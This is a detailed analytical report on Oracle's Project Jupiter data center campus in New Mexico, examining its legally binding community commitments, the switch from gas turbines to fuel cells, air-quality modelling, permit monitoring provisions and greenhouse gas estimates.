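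Oracle chose gas because it is available and reliable at this scale, and says the same cells could run on hydrogen or biogas if those fuels become practical. Oracle has also promised "100% carbon-free energy matching by 2031." Matching usually means paying for as much carbon-free electricity elsewhere as a site consumes, so the plant could keep using gas. Oracle also argues that the United States needs such campuses to stay ahead in AI.

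The company has also made this case directly to residents. In June, Oracle, Bloom and STACK held an open house and career fair in Sunland Park that drew both supporters and protesters (Salas, *Project Jupiter open house attracted supporters, concerned community members and protesters*, 2026). Oracle later disclosed that it had paid a political consulting firm, BrabenderCox, to promote the project (Searchlight New Mexico, *Oracle discloses $3.44 million in spending promoting Project Jupiter*, 2026). In its reply to critics of the fuel cells, Oracle asked people to judge the project partly on "the commitments being kept."

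### What the developers promised, and who has to deliver it

Under the leases that commissioners approved in September 2025, the companies pay the $360 million at $12 million a year for 30 years, according to Haussamen (2025), in *Project Jupiter's big promises are legally binding*. Oracle describes the money as being for "schools, infrastructure, and local services," but about 90% of it, $10,793,100 a year, goes to the county government. The Gadsden school district receives $820,456 a year, Las Cruces $240,018 and Hatch Valley $146,276, which together come to about $36 million over the 30 years. The total grew during the negotiations from the $300 million that BorderPlex's chairman, Lanham Napier, first proposed.

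A binding agreement also covers the $50 million for water and wastewater systems in the south of the county. The $6.9 million for other causes consists of:

- $4 million for workforce training, including a career center for the Las Cruces schools, and a public safety facility
- $1.5 million for a Boys and Girls Club building in Las Cruces
- $1 million for wildlife habitat
- $250,000 toward studying a desalination plant
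- $150,000 for public transportation between Las Cruces and Santa Teresa

These gifts are binding twice over, in the leases and in a memorandum of understanding whose other provisions have no legal force.

The leases state only an intention to employ 800 people, 50 of them part-time, within three years of the data centers opening, and a projection of 2,500 construction workers. The terms on pay are firmer. Salaries "shall" fall between $75,000 and $100,000, and employers must cover at least half of health insurance premiums. Oracle's public figures are much higher, at 4,000 construction jobs and 1,500 continuing ones, but its descriptions of the continuing jobs can include people who work elsewhere for other employers. In March 2026, Oracle's *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico* (2026) described them as "up to 1,500 ongoing jobs onsite or in the community," and by July the company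 was calling them "project-supported jobs."

| Promise | Where it appears | Force |
|---|---|---|
| $360 million over 30 years | Leases | Binding, in place of property tax |
| $50 million for water systems | Agreement with the county | Binding |
| $6.9 million for local causes | Leases and memorandum | Binding |
| 750 full-time and 50 part-time jobs | Leases | Stated as an intention |
| 2,500 construction jobs | Leases | Stated as a projection |
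| 4,000 construction and 1,500 continuing jobs | Oracle's letters and releases | Public estimate |

A draft lease let the county raise the company's annual payment if employment fell below 45 at the end of 2029 or 75 at the end of 2030 and 2031, with each part-time worker counting as half. A reader quoted this penalty in the comments under Haussamen's *County releases proposed Project Jupiter agreements* (2025). If the thresholds covered the whole campus, the developers could have hired a tenth of the intended workforce without penalty. The thresholds were in brackets in the draft, so the negotiators may have changed them later.

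The companies behind these commitments are little known. The leases are with YGI and, for the data centers, Red Chiles A to D and Green Chile Ventures. An October 2025 draft of Doña Ana County's *Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement* (2025) lists YGI, the four Red Chiles companies and the county as its parties, but not Oracle, which has made most of the public promises since.

### The case against the plant

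For opponents who want no gas plant at all, the change of technology doesn't solve the main problem, because someone still has to drill for natural gas, process it and pipe it to Santa Teresa. Earthworks argues that this causes as much leakage and other damage per unit of fuel as supplying any other gas plant. The project also needs a new pipeline, and once the companies have paid for it and the plant, they will want to use both for decades. Earthworks would rather the state invest in wind and solar power now.

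A second objection is the plant's size. In *Issues with Air Permit*, a comment filed with NMED, Wallack wrote that the plant would emit more greenhouse gas than the entire system of either El Paso Electric or PNM, New Mexico's largest utility. Those systems have capacities of about 2,900 MW and 2,700 MW, respectively. Wallack's figure for the plant, up to 10 million tons a year, comes from the original application. The draft permit's estimate is 8.82 million tons, and the October revision would bring emissions below 6 million.

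Maldonado, who directs a local group called the Empowerment Congress, asked state legislators in a presentation, *Project Jupiter*, who would live beside the plant. About 21,000 people live in Sunland Park, Santa Teresa and Anapra. Most are Latino and working-class, and they already have problems with their water and air. The project would bring jobs, but Maldonado argued that such jobs have brought limited long-term benefits to communities in other states.

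The Center for Biological Diversity, a national conservation group, joined the Sierra Club and others in filing technical comments arguing that the turbines would damage public health in New Mexico and El Paso, according to the Sierra Club Rio Grande Chapter. In August 2026 it went to the state Supreme Court over emergency wells that had supplied the construction site. Its attorney Colin Cox said officials had "cast aside" due process protections for Project Jupiter, according to News From The States' *NM residents protest pending Project Jupiter air quality permit*. The group objects both to the pollution and to what it sees as public agencies repeatedly making exceptions for one customer.

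Other opponents would accept a plant under strict conditions. Elaine Cimino of the advocacy group Common Ground Rising filed a 75-page comment asking NMED either to deny the permit or to order a much wider review. In *Project Jupiter and the Yucca Growth Infrastructures Air Permit Application*, Cimino (2026) objects that separate bodies are deciding on the air permit, water rights, utilities and tax breaks, so each decision may look reasonable by itself while nobody adds up the effects of the whole campus. Cimino also wants the applicant to show that the project is safe, instead of leaving residents to prove it is harmful.

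In *Public Comment Opposing Approval or Requesting Full Evidentiary Review*, Tumblety told NMED that an acceptable review would include a count of greenhouse gases from the gas well onward, independent checks of the emissions, cooling and water claims, and binding reports of the campus's actual energy and water use. It would also assess the combined regional effects and the burden on nearby communities.

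Disclosure matters to this group because it has often come late. In December 2025 the New Mexico Environmental Law Center complained that large parts of the turbine applications were blacked out, and asked for notices in Spanish as well as English and more time to comment, according to Buffalo's Fire's *NM Environmental Law Center calls for greater access* (2025). Two months earlier, state legislators led by Senator Jeff Steinborn had asked the county for more assurances on power, rates and water before it issued the bonds. One of the signers, Representative Sarah Silva, supports the project. (Silva is married to Haussamen, who disclosed this in reporting on the agreements.)

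The two camps overlap. Earthworks calls the project a fossil-fuel polluter "for decades to come," but in its petition it asks NMED to reject the permit "until" the developers meet certain safeguards. Tumblety's conditions are so demanding that a developer might see them as a refusal.

### Turbines or no plant: the baseline

Much of the public argument is about what to compare the fuel cells with. They would emit about 453 tons less NOx a year than the 490 tons allowed under the turbine plan's final caps, but about 37 tons more than empty desert. Stracener, another commenter, objected to Oracle's comparison: "The relevant question is not whether fuel cells are cleaner than turbines." Stracener thinks the question is whether this plant can run at this size without doing harm.

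Stracener asks the right question about local air. The turbines never received a permit, so the 92% cut is a difference between two proposals. It is good evidence that the developers improved their plan, but it won't make the air in Santa Teresa cleaner than it is now. Regulators reviewing an air permit add the proposed plant's emissions to existing pollution and compare the total with legal limits, regardless of what the applicant proposed before. A small addition may still be acceptable.

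Carbon dioxide is harder to assess, because it warms the climate equally wherever a plant releases it. If New Mexico refused the permit and Oracle ran the same computers on simple-cycle turbines in another state, global emissions would be higher than if the state had approved it. If Oracle instead used wind, solar and batteries, or built nothing, the refusal would avoid millions of tons of emissions a year. Oracle's comparison applies only to the first case, and the opponents' comparison only to the second. In August 2026, a speaker made a version of the opponents' point to a legislative committee, citing Project Jupiter and saying that microgrids emit significant amounts of greenhouse gases whether they run on gas turbines or fuel cells, according to News From The States.

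Supporters and opponents judge the project's payments to the county against different baselines. Oracle presents the $360 million as a gain over having no campus. People who call the bonds a subsidy compare it with the property tax the campus would owe without them. The annual payment of $12 million is less than a hundredth of one percent of the planned $165 billion investment, though that comparison exaggerates the tax break because most of the investment is for equipment and would be spread over many years. The county also approved a break on gross receipts tax, New Mexico's equivalent of a sales tax. Supporters can fairly reply that without these incentives the developers might have gone elsewhere, and the county would have received neither the tax nor the payments.

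### Whether anyone can enforce the promises

Commissioner Manuel Sanchez, who voted for the bonds, pushed before the vote to get the developers' pledges into the leases. He has since argued that the county must hold the developers to them. Critics doubt that it will. Haussamen (2025) reported in *Project Jupiter bond agreements are still changing* that Susana Chaparro, the only commissioner to vote no, was still worried a month later because the agreements the commission had approved kept changing.

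Doña Ana County's *A Resolution Regarding Communication on Project Jupiter* (2026), from April, records that commissioners approved the bonds on the understanding that both the data centers and the power plant would use closed-loop cooling. They later learned from the news media that a tenant apparently did not plan to use it for the power plant. In June, county staff said the project was out of compliance because it had not filed two quarterly job reports, according to Salas in *Project Jupiter 'out of compliance', say Doña Ana County Commissioners and staff*. But the companies had no jobs to report for the first deadline, and the state had not finished the online portal for the second. The county was also still waiting for environmental agreements it had requested.

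In September, commissioners took up a resolution to create a Community Monitoring Committee, Gallegos (2026) reported in *Doña Ana County Commissioners to appoint representatives*. Oracle told them that month that it would adopt its own accountability measures, according to Salas (2026) in *Oracle representatives update Doña Ana County Board of Commissioners on Project Jupiter*. At an October meeting, however, commissioners objected to last-minute announcements from the company, Salas (2026) reported in *Doña Ana County commissioners challenge Oracle representatives during Project Jupiter presentation*.

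Oracle's plan to connect the campus to El Paso Electric led to a dispute with the county, since the developers had committed to generating their own power. On October 27 the commissioners voted 5–0 to authorize a formal notice of a potential breach of the bond agreements, according to Willis (2026), in *Doña Ana County commissioners authorize potential Project Jupiter breach notice*. On December 1 Oracle proposed a new agreement, offering another $592 million in community benefits and asking the county to change the existing terms and allow the connection, as Willis (2026) reported in *Oracle offers $592 million in new benefits*. The original package was worth $416.9 million. Commissioners asked about electricity costs, water rights and legal safeguards.

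Supporters can argue that the agreements evidently have some force, because Oracle is offering a great deal of money to change one. Opponents can respond that the promise of a self-sufficient campus helped win the 2025 vote, yet it was open to negotiation a year later, before the power plant had been built.

### Who carries the risk

Oracle says it will pay if the fuel cells cost more than planned or wear out early, and that the bonds give lenders no claim on the county's taxes. The first set of bonds is consistent with this account. Doña Ana County's *Bond Purchase Agreement* (2025), for $15 billion, names Yucca Growth Infrastructure Purchaser, LLC as the buyer. The buyer appears from its name to be an affiliate of YGI, so the developers' side would be lending to itself, and the developers and whoever finances them would bear the first losses from a default.

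Opponents mostly worry about losses that bondholders would not bear. Cimino warns that groundwater contamination could outlast the campus. Tumblety argues that the project harms land, water and air, and that the harm falls disproportionately on rural communities already under environmental stress. Because it is much harder for a company to promise compensation for an aquifer or years of worse air than to promise to pay its electricity bill, these commenters want proof before the permit is issued and put less weight on payments afterward.

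The public also faces some financial risk. The owners of a limited liability company are not normally liable for its debts. If the tenant left after ten years, the remaining $240 million in payments to the county and schools would depend on what the leaseholding companies still owned, or on whether a richer parent had guaranteed the money. Oracle also states in a footnote to its press releases that its commitments and projections on jobs, tax revenue and investment "assume the air permit and pipeline are approved, as originally planned." The builders started work before the state had decided on the permit, so a refusal could leave the county holding title to an unfinished campus without the jobs and revenue that persuaded commissioners to back it.

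## Local air quality

Oracle and BorderPlex cited the 92% cut in NOx to support their promise to protect local air, but that figure compares two plans. It is harder to determine what the plant would add to already polluted air, and how the state would find out if the estimates were wrong.

### The limits beside the turbine plan

The New Mexico Environment Department's draft permit would set annual limits on NOx, carbon monoxide (CO), PM2.5, sulfur dioxide and volatile organic compounds (VOCs), which are carbon-based gases that help form ozone.

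| Tons per year | Turbine plan | Fuel-cell limit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOx | 490 | 37.2 | 92% |
| PM2.5 | 434.4 | 75.4 | 83% |
| CO | about 489 | 161.2 | 67% |
| VOCs | 161 to 200 | 124.0 | 23% to 38% |
| Sulfur dioxide | 201.1 | 0.1 | over 99.9% |

The turbine figures for NOx, PM2.5 and sulfur dioxide come from the January notices. Using the November NOx caps, which total about 499 tons, barely changes the result. The CO figure is derived from Oracle's stated 67% cut. Oracle's stated 38% cut in VOCs implies that the turbines would have emitted about 200 tons. However, Acoma, LLC's November application sheets, *Ozone MERPs* for the west plant and *Ozone MERPs* for the east, give a combined 161 to 181 tons, depending on the choice of turbines. Acoma may have raised its VOC estimate when it revised the applications.

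The 92% figure for NOx, if anything, understates the reduction. It compares the fuel cells' emissions at full output all year with a cap on the turbines' emissions, which could have reached 909 tons without it. Measured against the uncapped 909 tons, the reduction would be 96%. A small part of the reduction comes from the new plant being about 13% smaller.

Each limit except the one for sulfur dioxide comes from an emission rate, the plant's maximum annual output and a 15% margin. For NOx:

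0.003 pounds per MWh × 21,567,164 MWh ÷ 2,000 × 1.15 = 37.2 tons

The same calculation gives the other limits, using rates of 0.013 for CO, 0.010 for VOCs and 0.00608 for PM2.5. If a rate is wrong, the corresponding limit is wrong by the same proportion.

CO deserves more attention than it has had in the public debate. CO emissions would reach the 250-ton threshold for stricter federal review at 1.55 times their limit, while NOx emissions would have to be almost seven times theirs. The plant would become a major source if its fuel cells averaged 0.023 pounds of CO per MWh at full output, instead of the expected 0.013.

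The plant would also emit about 1.4 tons a year of hazardous air pollutants, mostly methanol. The federal thresholds are 10 tons a year for any single pollutant and 25 for all of them combined. The draft permit's figure for xylenes, 0.7 tons, is probably a misprint for 0.07, because the listed pollutants otherwise add up to more than the total.

These figures assume that the data centers emit nothing themselves. According to the New Mexico Environment Department's statement of basis, the companies expect the data centers to need no backup generators and no equipment that requires an air permit. That would benefit neighbors, because even a modern diesel generator emits hundreds of times as much NOx per MWh as these fuel cells should. If the companies later added generators, the department would have to decide whether to count the data centers and the power plant as one source.

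### How the dispersion model works

Permits limit the tons of pollutants that leave the stacks. Regulators use a dispersion model to estimate the resulting concentrations in the air people breathe, in micrograms per cubic meter (µg/m³), and compare them with health standards. Trinity Consultants ran AERMOD, the standard federal model, for the applicant. A state modeler checked the work in the New Mexico Environment Department's *10883 Yucca Growth Infrastructure-YGI Microgrid Modeling Review Report* (June 16, 2026).

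A model of this kind treats the exhaust from each stack as a plume that drifts with the wind and spreads as it goes. In the simplest version, the concentration at ground level directly downwind is:

C = Q ÷ (π × u × σy × σz) × exp(−H² ÷ 2σz²)

Q is the emission rate and u is the wind speed. The two σ terms measure how far the plume has spread sideways and vertically, which depends on distance and turbulence. H is the height of the plume's center. Doubling the emissions doubles the concentration, a stronger wind lowers it, and a high plume reaches the ground only after it has spread out. AERMOD adds corrections for hills, buildings and the uneven mixing of air on sunny afternoons.

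The run used five years of hourly weather data from Sunland Park (2018 to 2022). For each of the nearly 44,000 hours, the program added up the contributions of all 2,275 stacks at thousands of points on a grid. The points were 50 meters apart at the fence and 2 kilometers apart at the grid's outer edge, 50 kilometers away.

The stacks would be 30 feet high, only about 5 feet higher than the 425 housings around them. Wind passing over a building leaves a turbulent wake that can pull exhaust toward the ground, an effect called downwash. AERMOD includes downwash, which probably explains why the highest particle concentrations occur at the plant's western fence.

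At least one of the stack figures used in the modeling must be too high. At the width and temperature that the modelers assumed, and a speed of 16.4 feet per second, the exhaust from 2,275 stacks would carry about 6 GW of heat. But the plant would take in only about 4.7 GW of energy as gas, and about half of that would leave as electricity. Extra heat makes a modeled plume rise higher, so the error probably lowered the predicted concentrations at ground level, though only a new model run could show by how much.

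### What the June review found

The review ends if the plant's own contribution is below the significant impact level. Otherwise, the modeler adds pollution from other sources and a background measurement. For this plant, the modeler used 351 other sources within 50 kilometers and a background measurement from the monitor at Desert View Elementary School in Sunland Park.

| µg/m³ | Plant alone | With other sources and background | Compared with | Share |
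|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO2, 1 hour | 5.68 | not needed | 7.52 (significance) | 76% |
| NO2, annual | 0.33 | not needed | 1 (significance) | 33% |
| CO, 1 hour | 29.1 | not needed | 2,000 (significance) | 1.5% |
| CO, 8 hours | 16.9 | not needed | 500 (significance) | 3.4% |
| PM10, 24 hours | 4.92 | 78.1 | 150 (standard) | 52% |
| PM2.5, 24 hours | 3.18 | 27.5 | 35 (standard) | 79% |
| PM2.5, annual | 0.75 | 8.20 | 12 (standard used) | 68% |

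Nitrogen dioxide (NO2) is the part of NOx that has its own health standard, and PM10 is particles up to 10 micrometers across. Sulfur dioxide came to 0.2% of its significance level. The department concluded that the plant would not cause or contribute to a violation of any standard and that the permit could be issued.

The NO2 figure is close to the threshold it is compared with, but that threshold is small relative to the national one-hour standard of 188 µg/m³. The plant would add about 3% of the national standard at the worst point. The coordinates of that point place it about 15 kilometers from the plant, on higher ground on the west side of El Paso, Texas, where a plume drifting at a steady height through calm air might meet the rising land. The grid points at that distance were a kilometer apart, so a somewhat higher peak could lie between them.

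Particles matter more, as they were the only pollutants that needed the second stage. Pollution already in the air makes up most of each total. Parts of the method are conservative. A monitor in a town probably records more pollution than one in open desert would, and its readings already include some of the emissions that the modeler added separately. The highest concentrations also occur at the fence, so the houses in Santa Teresa, 3.6 miles away, would get less.

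### Which particle standard applies

The review compares the annual PM2.5 total with a standard of 12 µg/m³. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered that standard to 9 µg/m³ in February 2024, more than two years before the review. In November 2025 the agency, under a new administration, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the lower standard. Unless the court has done so, the 9 µg/m³ standard still applies, and the department tested the plant against the wrong standard.

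The plant would still meet the new standard, since a total of 8.2 µg/m³ is 91% of the new limit of 9, compared with 68% of the old limit of 12. But the margin shrinks from 3.8 µg/m³ to 0.8, roughly the amount the plant itself would add. The plant could add a little more than twice the modeled amount and still meet the new standard, compared with several times the modeled amount under the old one.

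### The doubled estimates

That margin became important in October, when state staff noted that some estimates of pollutant concentrations had doubled in recent modeling of the plant, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). Possible causes include a correction to the exhaust figures or a new arrangement of the stacks.

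The plant's CO contribution could double many times and stay below the significance level. If its 24-hour PM2.5 contribution doubled, the total would rise to about 30.7 µg/m³, still below the standard of 35. If its one-hour NO2 contribution doubled, it would reach 11.4 µg/m³, above the significance level. That would not necessarily violate the standard, but the department would have to add other sources and background levels to find out.

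Annual PM2.5 is the difficult case. Doubling the plant's share brings the total to about 8.95 µg/m³, well below the 12 µg/m³ standard but only just below the 9 µg/m³ standard. The choice of standard made no difference to the June result, but at this level it could decide whether the plant passes.

The day after Searchlight's story, Oracle and YGI proposed the revision that Oracle describes as a 35% cut in permitted emissions. If that cut applies equally to every pollutant and the layout stays the same, the annual PM2.5 total would be about 8.4 even with a doubled contribution from the project. A doubled one-hour NO2 contribution would be about 7.4, just under the significance level. The revision would therefore offset most of the increase from a doubling.

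### Ozone and the Sunland Park area

No stack at the plant would emit ozone in any important amount. Ozone forms in the air from NOx and VOCs on sunny days. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide, and the freed oxygen atom joins an oxygen molecule:

NO₂ + sunlight → NO + O

O + O₂ → O₃

The nitric oxide left over then destroys ozone and turns back into nitrogen dioxide:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

By themselves, these reactions form a cycle in which ozone does not build up. VOCs change this because, as they break down in sunlight, they form reactive fragments that turn nitric oxide back into nitrogen dioxide without using up ozone. The pollution can travel many miles while this happens, so a source outside a polluted area can still add to its ozone.

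The Sunland Park area, which fails the federal ozone standard, runs from the Texas line west to longitude 106°36′36″ and from the Mexican border north to latitude 31°49′30″. The plant would be west of it. The June review puts the area about 6 miles away, but the legal boundary and the plant's coordinates give about 4 miles to the nearest edge. The environmental consultancy Ramboll's study for the Texas environmental agency, *Federal Clean Air Act El Paso County §179B Demonstration*, covers the wider El Paso–Las Cruces area. Section 179B of the Clean Air Act offers relief to places that would meet a standard but for pollution from abroad, in this case from Ciudad Juárez.

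Under New Mexico's rules, a plant outside such an area "affects" it if the plant's modeled zone of significant impact overlaps the area. The New Mexico Environment Department usually relies on monitors instead of requiring an ozone analysis for each application, according to its May public notice. It made an exception here and published two estimates of the plant's effect on eight-hour ozone, 1.546 µg/m³ in the June review and 0.18 µg/m³ in the July statement of basis. Both are below the significance level of 1.96 µg/m³, but the first is nearly nine times the second.

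The explanation is in the inputs. Both calculations use MERPs, or "modeled emission rates for precursors." A MERP is the number of tons per year of NOx or VOCs that would raise ozone by exactly the significance level, which is 1 part per billion (ppb) or 1.96 µg/m³. To estimate a plant's effect, a modeler divides its emissions by the MERPs and adds the results. Acoma's turbine sheets show the department's general formula:

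Ozone = (NOx ÷ 340 + VOCs ÷ 4,679) × 1.96 µg/m³

The general formula gives exactly 1.546 with 250 tons of each pollutant, and 0.27 with this plant's limits of 37.2 and 124 tons. The June review calls its calculation "project-specific," but it almost certainly used the 250-ton limit for a smaller source instead of the plant's own limits.

The lower figure comes from the application. Yucca Growth Infrastructure used MERPs for a hypothetical source in Otero County, the next county to the northeast, where it takes 413.5 tons of NOx or 82,121 tons of VOCs to raise ozone by 1 ppb. The result was 0.0915 ppb, or 0.18 µg/m³. (The application misplaces a decimal point in the modeled effect of VOCs, but the final figure is right.) The New Mexico Environment Department's *Administrative Record Index* (2026) lists a Ramboll memorandum on the plant's ozone impact, dated June 28, between the two publications,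 but both figures can be calculated without it.

The fuel cell plant's ozone effect would be small by either set of MERPs, between 9% and 14% of the significance level. Using the same method for the turbines, Acoma calculated 1.45 to 1.49 µg/m³ for the west plant and about the same for the east, each below the significance level. Together they come to about 2.9 µg/m³, well over that level, and they also exceed it with the more lenient Otero County values. Splitting the turbine project in two therefore helped it with ozone as well as with the 250-ton threshold, and the switch to fuel cells removed a real problem for Sunland Park.

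### The evidence for the emission rates

All of these results depend on how much a Bloom fuel cell actually emits. The statement of basis lists other Bloom projects, but those in operation are much smaller than Project Jupiter. The largest, a 24.9 MW plant at Red Lion, Delaware, is about a hundredth the size. Delaware also has a 2.6 MW plant, and Intel has roughly 20 MW in Santa Clara, California. All three use an older model, the Energy Server 5. A 560 MW project in Texas, not yet built, would use the same 6.5 model as Project Jupiter.

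Plant size matters less here than it would for a turbine because a large Bloom plant is many copies of a small one. A good test of a few units is therefore useful evidence about thousands. The change of model and the age of the cells are bigger uncertainties. The department's list covers capacity and permit status but contains no emission measurements. On May 28, according to the record index, the contractor ERG gave the department a review of recent emissions tests on solid oxide fuel cells. That review is the obvious place to look for support, but neither the draft permit nor the statement of basis cites its findings.

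The NOx rate matches the one on Bloom's data sheet, so the limit is the manufacturer's figure plus 15%. Bloom gives no rate for particles and says its equipment emits none, so YGI took its particle rate from existing stack tests. Bloom says the test method may give readings that are too high and that the particles it caught were dust from the intake air.

Dust can explain only part of the estimate at this site. At the Sunland Park monitor's average of 7.3 µg/m³, all the air passing through the plant in a year would carry about 9 tons of PM2.5, even at the model's overstated exhaust flow, while the estimate is about 66 tons before the 15% margin. The rest must be measurement error or particles that the equipment produces. PM2.5 is the pollutant with the least room for error, and its emission rate is the most disputed. The concern about the 9 µg/m³ standard is justified if the tests are right,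 but not if Bloom is right, because the plant would then add almost nothing to the PM2.5 around it.

### How the state would check

The plant would have no pollution-control equipment. This is less of a concern because the low NOx comes from the cells' temperature, not from a filter or catalyst that could fail unnoticed. However, Oracle (2026) told the state in a March letter that the turbines would have had continuous emissions monitoring. The fuel cells' emissions would be measured only occasionally, although their gas flow, electrical output, temperature and pressure would be measured continuously.

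Under the draft permit, the operator would test 1% of newly running clusters each quarter, with a minimum of six when fewer than 600 are due. If builders completed about 285 clusters a quarter for two years, the operator would run 48 initial tests, covering about 2% of the clusters. After that, it would test 1% of the clusters each year, about 23, starting with the least efficient. At that rate, testing every cluster once would take about a century. Starting with the least efficient clusters is sensible with so few tests, because they are more likely to leave fuel unreacted.

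If every early result is below 75% of the expected rates, or too low for the method to detect, the operator may reduce testing further, to two clusters a year from each year's group of installations. The 1% requirement returns only if a result is more than ten times the expected rate. For NOx, that trigger is 0.03 pounds per MWh. If the whole plant emitted NOx at that rate, it would release about 324 tons a year, almost nine times its limit and more than the 250-ton threshold. The department does not explain why the trigger is so high.

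The compliance formula is much stricter because each month the operator must multiply the plant's electrical output by the highest rate found in the latest stack tests. A high result from one cluster is therefore applied to all 2,275. A single NOx result of 0.006 pounds per MWh, twice the expected rate, would raise the plant's calculated emissions at full output to 65 tons a year, above its 37.2-ton limit. The operator would have to report excess emissions, though the reduced testing schedule could continue.

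The expected NOx concentration in the exhaust is a few tens of parts per billion, while stack testers usually work in parts per million. Many tests may therefore detect no NOx, and the draft permit's formula does not specify what emission rate to use in that case. If the operator entered zero, the plant would comply automatically, but entering the detection limit could make a clean plant appear to violate its permit. The department could resolve this by adding a sentence to the final permit that specifies which rate to use.

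The draft permit is weaker on leaks. It requires at least 98% of the gas entering the plant to reach the fuel cells, so up to 2% could be lost. YGI assumes the gas is about 2% VOCs by weight. On that assumption, a 2% loss would release nearly 1,200 tons of VOCs a year, more than nine times the VOC limit. Even if the cells emitted no VOCs, leaks would have to stay below about 0.2% of the gas to meet the limit. The required flow meters are accurate only to within 2%, so they could not reliably detect a leak of that size, and the operator might never know that the plant was violating its permit.

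The operator would have 90 days after the permit is issued to propose the temperature and pressure ranges that indicate a fault, so residents cannot comment on those ranges beforehand. Under the draft permit, the department could establish a violation using credible evidence from third parties, which could include measurements by neighbors or universities. The plant would also need a federal Title V operating permit because its CO and VOC emissions exceed that program's separate threshold of 100 tons a year.

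### Oracle's pledge to cut NOx elsewhere

In its March letter, Oracle said it had already identified opportunities for the 100 tons of permanent NOx cuts it offered to fund in New Mexico or the regional airshed. It was also considering capping abandoned oil and gas wells and electrifying local buses. The 100 tons would have offset about a fifth of the turbines' 490 tons, but it is almost three times the fuel cells' 37.2 tons, so the region would have less NOx than without the plant.

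That would be the best available answer to opponents who compare the fuel cells with empty desert. But the letter describes a goal, with no named projects or deadline, and the draft permit does not include that goal. The benefit to local residents would also depend on where emissions are cut. Replacing diesel buses in Sunland Park or El Paso would clean the air that the plant affects. Cutting emissions in the oil fields at the other end of New Mexico would also count toward the 100 tons, but would not improve the air for people who live near the plant.

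## Greenhouse gases and New Mexico's climate law

Replacing the planned turbines with fuel cells would eliminate most of the plant's local pollution but much less of its greenhouse gas emissions. The carbon in natural gas becomes carbon dioxide whether the gas burns or reacts in a fuel cell, so the plant's effect on the climate depends mainly on how much gas it uses.

### How the estimate fell

| Date | Plan | Greenhouse gases, tons per year |
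|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 41 turbines | over 14 million |
| April 2026 | Fuel cells, first notice | about 10.1 million |
| July 2026 | Fuel cells, draft permit | 8,820,970 |
| October 2026 | Fuel cells, proposed revision | about 5.7 million |

Source New Mexico's *New Mexico Project Jupiter data center developers announce new plans* and Oil & Gas Watch's *Massive New Mexico data center tries to greenwash environmental impact* both give the first two figures, though Source New Mexico rounds the second to 10 million. The last figure is the draft permit's total minus Oracle's promised 35% cut.

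The greenhouse gas estimate probably dropped from 10.1 million to 8.8 million tons because the first notice included a 15% margin that the draft permit left out. Yucca Growth Infrastructure (YGI) added this margin to its estimates for most other pollutants, and 8,820,970 tons plus 15% is 10.14 million. The NOx estimate stayed at exactly 37.2 tons between April and July, so the plant's size and planned output had not changed.

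In its July letter to the state, Oracle said the fuel cells would emit 21% less carbon dioxide than the turbines in the January application. Based on the published totals, the cut would be larger, at 28% with the margin and 37% without it. Oracle may have mixed short and metric tons, since the turbines' 14 million short tons equal 12.7 million metric tons, and the fuel cells' figure of 10.1 million is about a fifth less than that. It may also have used a lower January estimate for the turbines.

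Most of the 35% emissions cut in the October revision must come from a lower limit on how much electricity the plant may generate or how much gas it may use. To achieve the full cut at the same output, the cells would have to emit about 530 pounds of carbon dioxide per MWh, and the lowest figure on Bloom's data sheet is 679.

### What the plant would probably emit

All four figures are upper limits. The draft permit's total assumes that every fuel cell runs at full power all 8,760 hours of the year, which no data center would require. The plant would have spare capacity, as Robin has written, and Oracle pointed out in its March letter about the turbines that its data centers rarely need their cooling equipment at full power. The Texas Tribune, which published a review of permits for gas plants at Texas data centers, also notes that actual emissions are usually lower than the estimates.

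| Average output | Electricity per year | Greenhouse gases per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2,462 MW (ceiling) | 21.6 million MWh | 8.8 million tons |
| 1,800 MW | 15.8 million MWh | 6.4 million tons |
| 1,600 MW | 14.0 million MWh | 5.7 million tons |
| 1,000 MW | 8.8 million MWh | 3.6 million tons |

The 1,600 MW row matches the October revision, which suggests that the developers expect the finished campus to average at most about 1,600 MW.

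Selling surplus power to the regional grid, as Robin hopes to do, could push emissions back up. Every extra MWh would add about 818 pounds of greenhouse gases at Santa Teresa. Total emissions would fall if that electricity replaced power from an older gas plant, but rise if it replaced solar power.

### Emissions per megawatt-hour

The rate of 818 pounds comes from dividing the draft permit's total by its cap on output:

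8,820,970 tons × 2,000 ÷ 21,567,164 MWh = 818 pounds per MWh

| | Pounds of carbon dioxide per MWh |
|---|---|
| Bloom data sheet, best figure | 679 |
| Large new combined-cycle plant | about 740 |
| Draft permit | 818 |
| Bloom data sheet, worst figure | 833 |
| Average US gas plant | 970 |
| Acoma's turbines | about 1,130 |

The fuel cells would emit 28% less greenhouse gas per MWh than the turbines, but about 11% more than a large new combined-cycle plant. At full output, a combined-cycle plant would emit nearly 900,000 tons a year less than the draft permit's total. But it would emit more NOx, and losing one of its few large units would remove far more power at once than losing one fuel cell. Oracle's choice therefore makes more sense for limiting local air pollution than for cutting carbon emissions.

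Opponents also compare the plant with the region's utilities. El Paso Electric emitted about 3.1 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2025, and PNM emitted about 5.3 million in 2022. Their combined 8.4 million tons is slightly less than the draft permit's ceiling. At an average output of 1,800 MW, the plant would emit more than either utility but less than both combined. Each utility has more generating capacity than Project Jupiter would, but some of that capacity is nuclear or solar and much of it is idle outside peak hours, while the campus would run on gas day and night.

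### Methane

Burning all the gas that the draft permit allows would produce about 8.2 million tons of carbon dioxide, if the gas has the usual energy content. That is almost 600,000 tons less than the emissions estimate, and the difference is unexplained.

The gap most likely exists because the estimate's emission rate and the fuel cap assume different efficiencies or different gas. Leaked methane could also account for the gap if about 0.8% of the gas escaped without reacting, because over a century a ton of methane causes about 28 times as much warming as a ton of carbon dioxide. But the estimate probably includes little or no leaked methane. The draft permit's total equals 818 pounds times the output cap, to the nearest ton, so YGI evidently multiplied the plant's output by a fixed rate and didn't add up separate sources. That rate also falls within Bloom's range for carbon dioxide alone.

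Yucca Growth Infrastructure (YGI) estimated methane emissions from one source, purging the desulfurization vessels at start-up. It calculated that this would release 16.45 tons of methane, equivalent to about 460 tons of carbon dioxide, which is trivial for a plant this size.

Leaks inside the plant could matter much more. The draft permit requires the plant's gas meter to be accurate only to within 2%, so a loss of about that size might go unnoticed. At the maximum fuel use, it would release about 58,000 tons of methane:

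58,000 × 28 = 1.6 million tons CO2e

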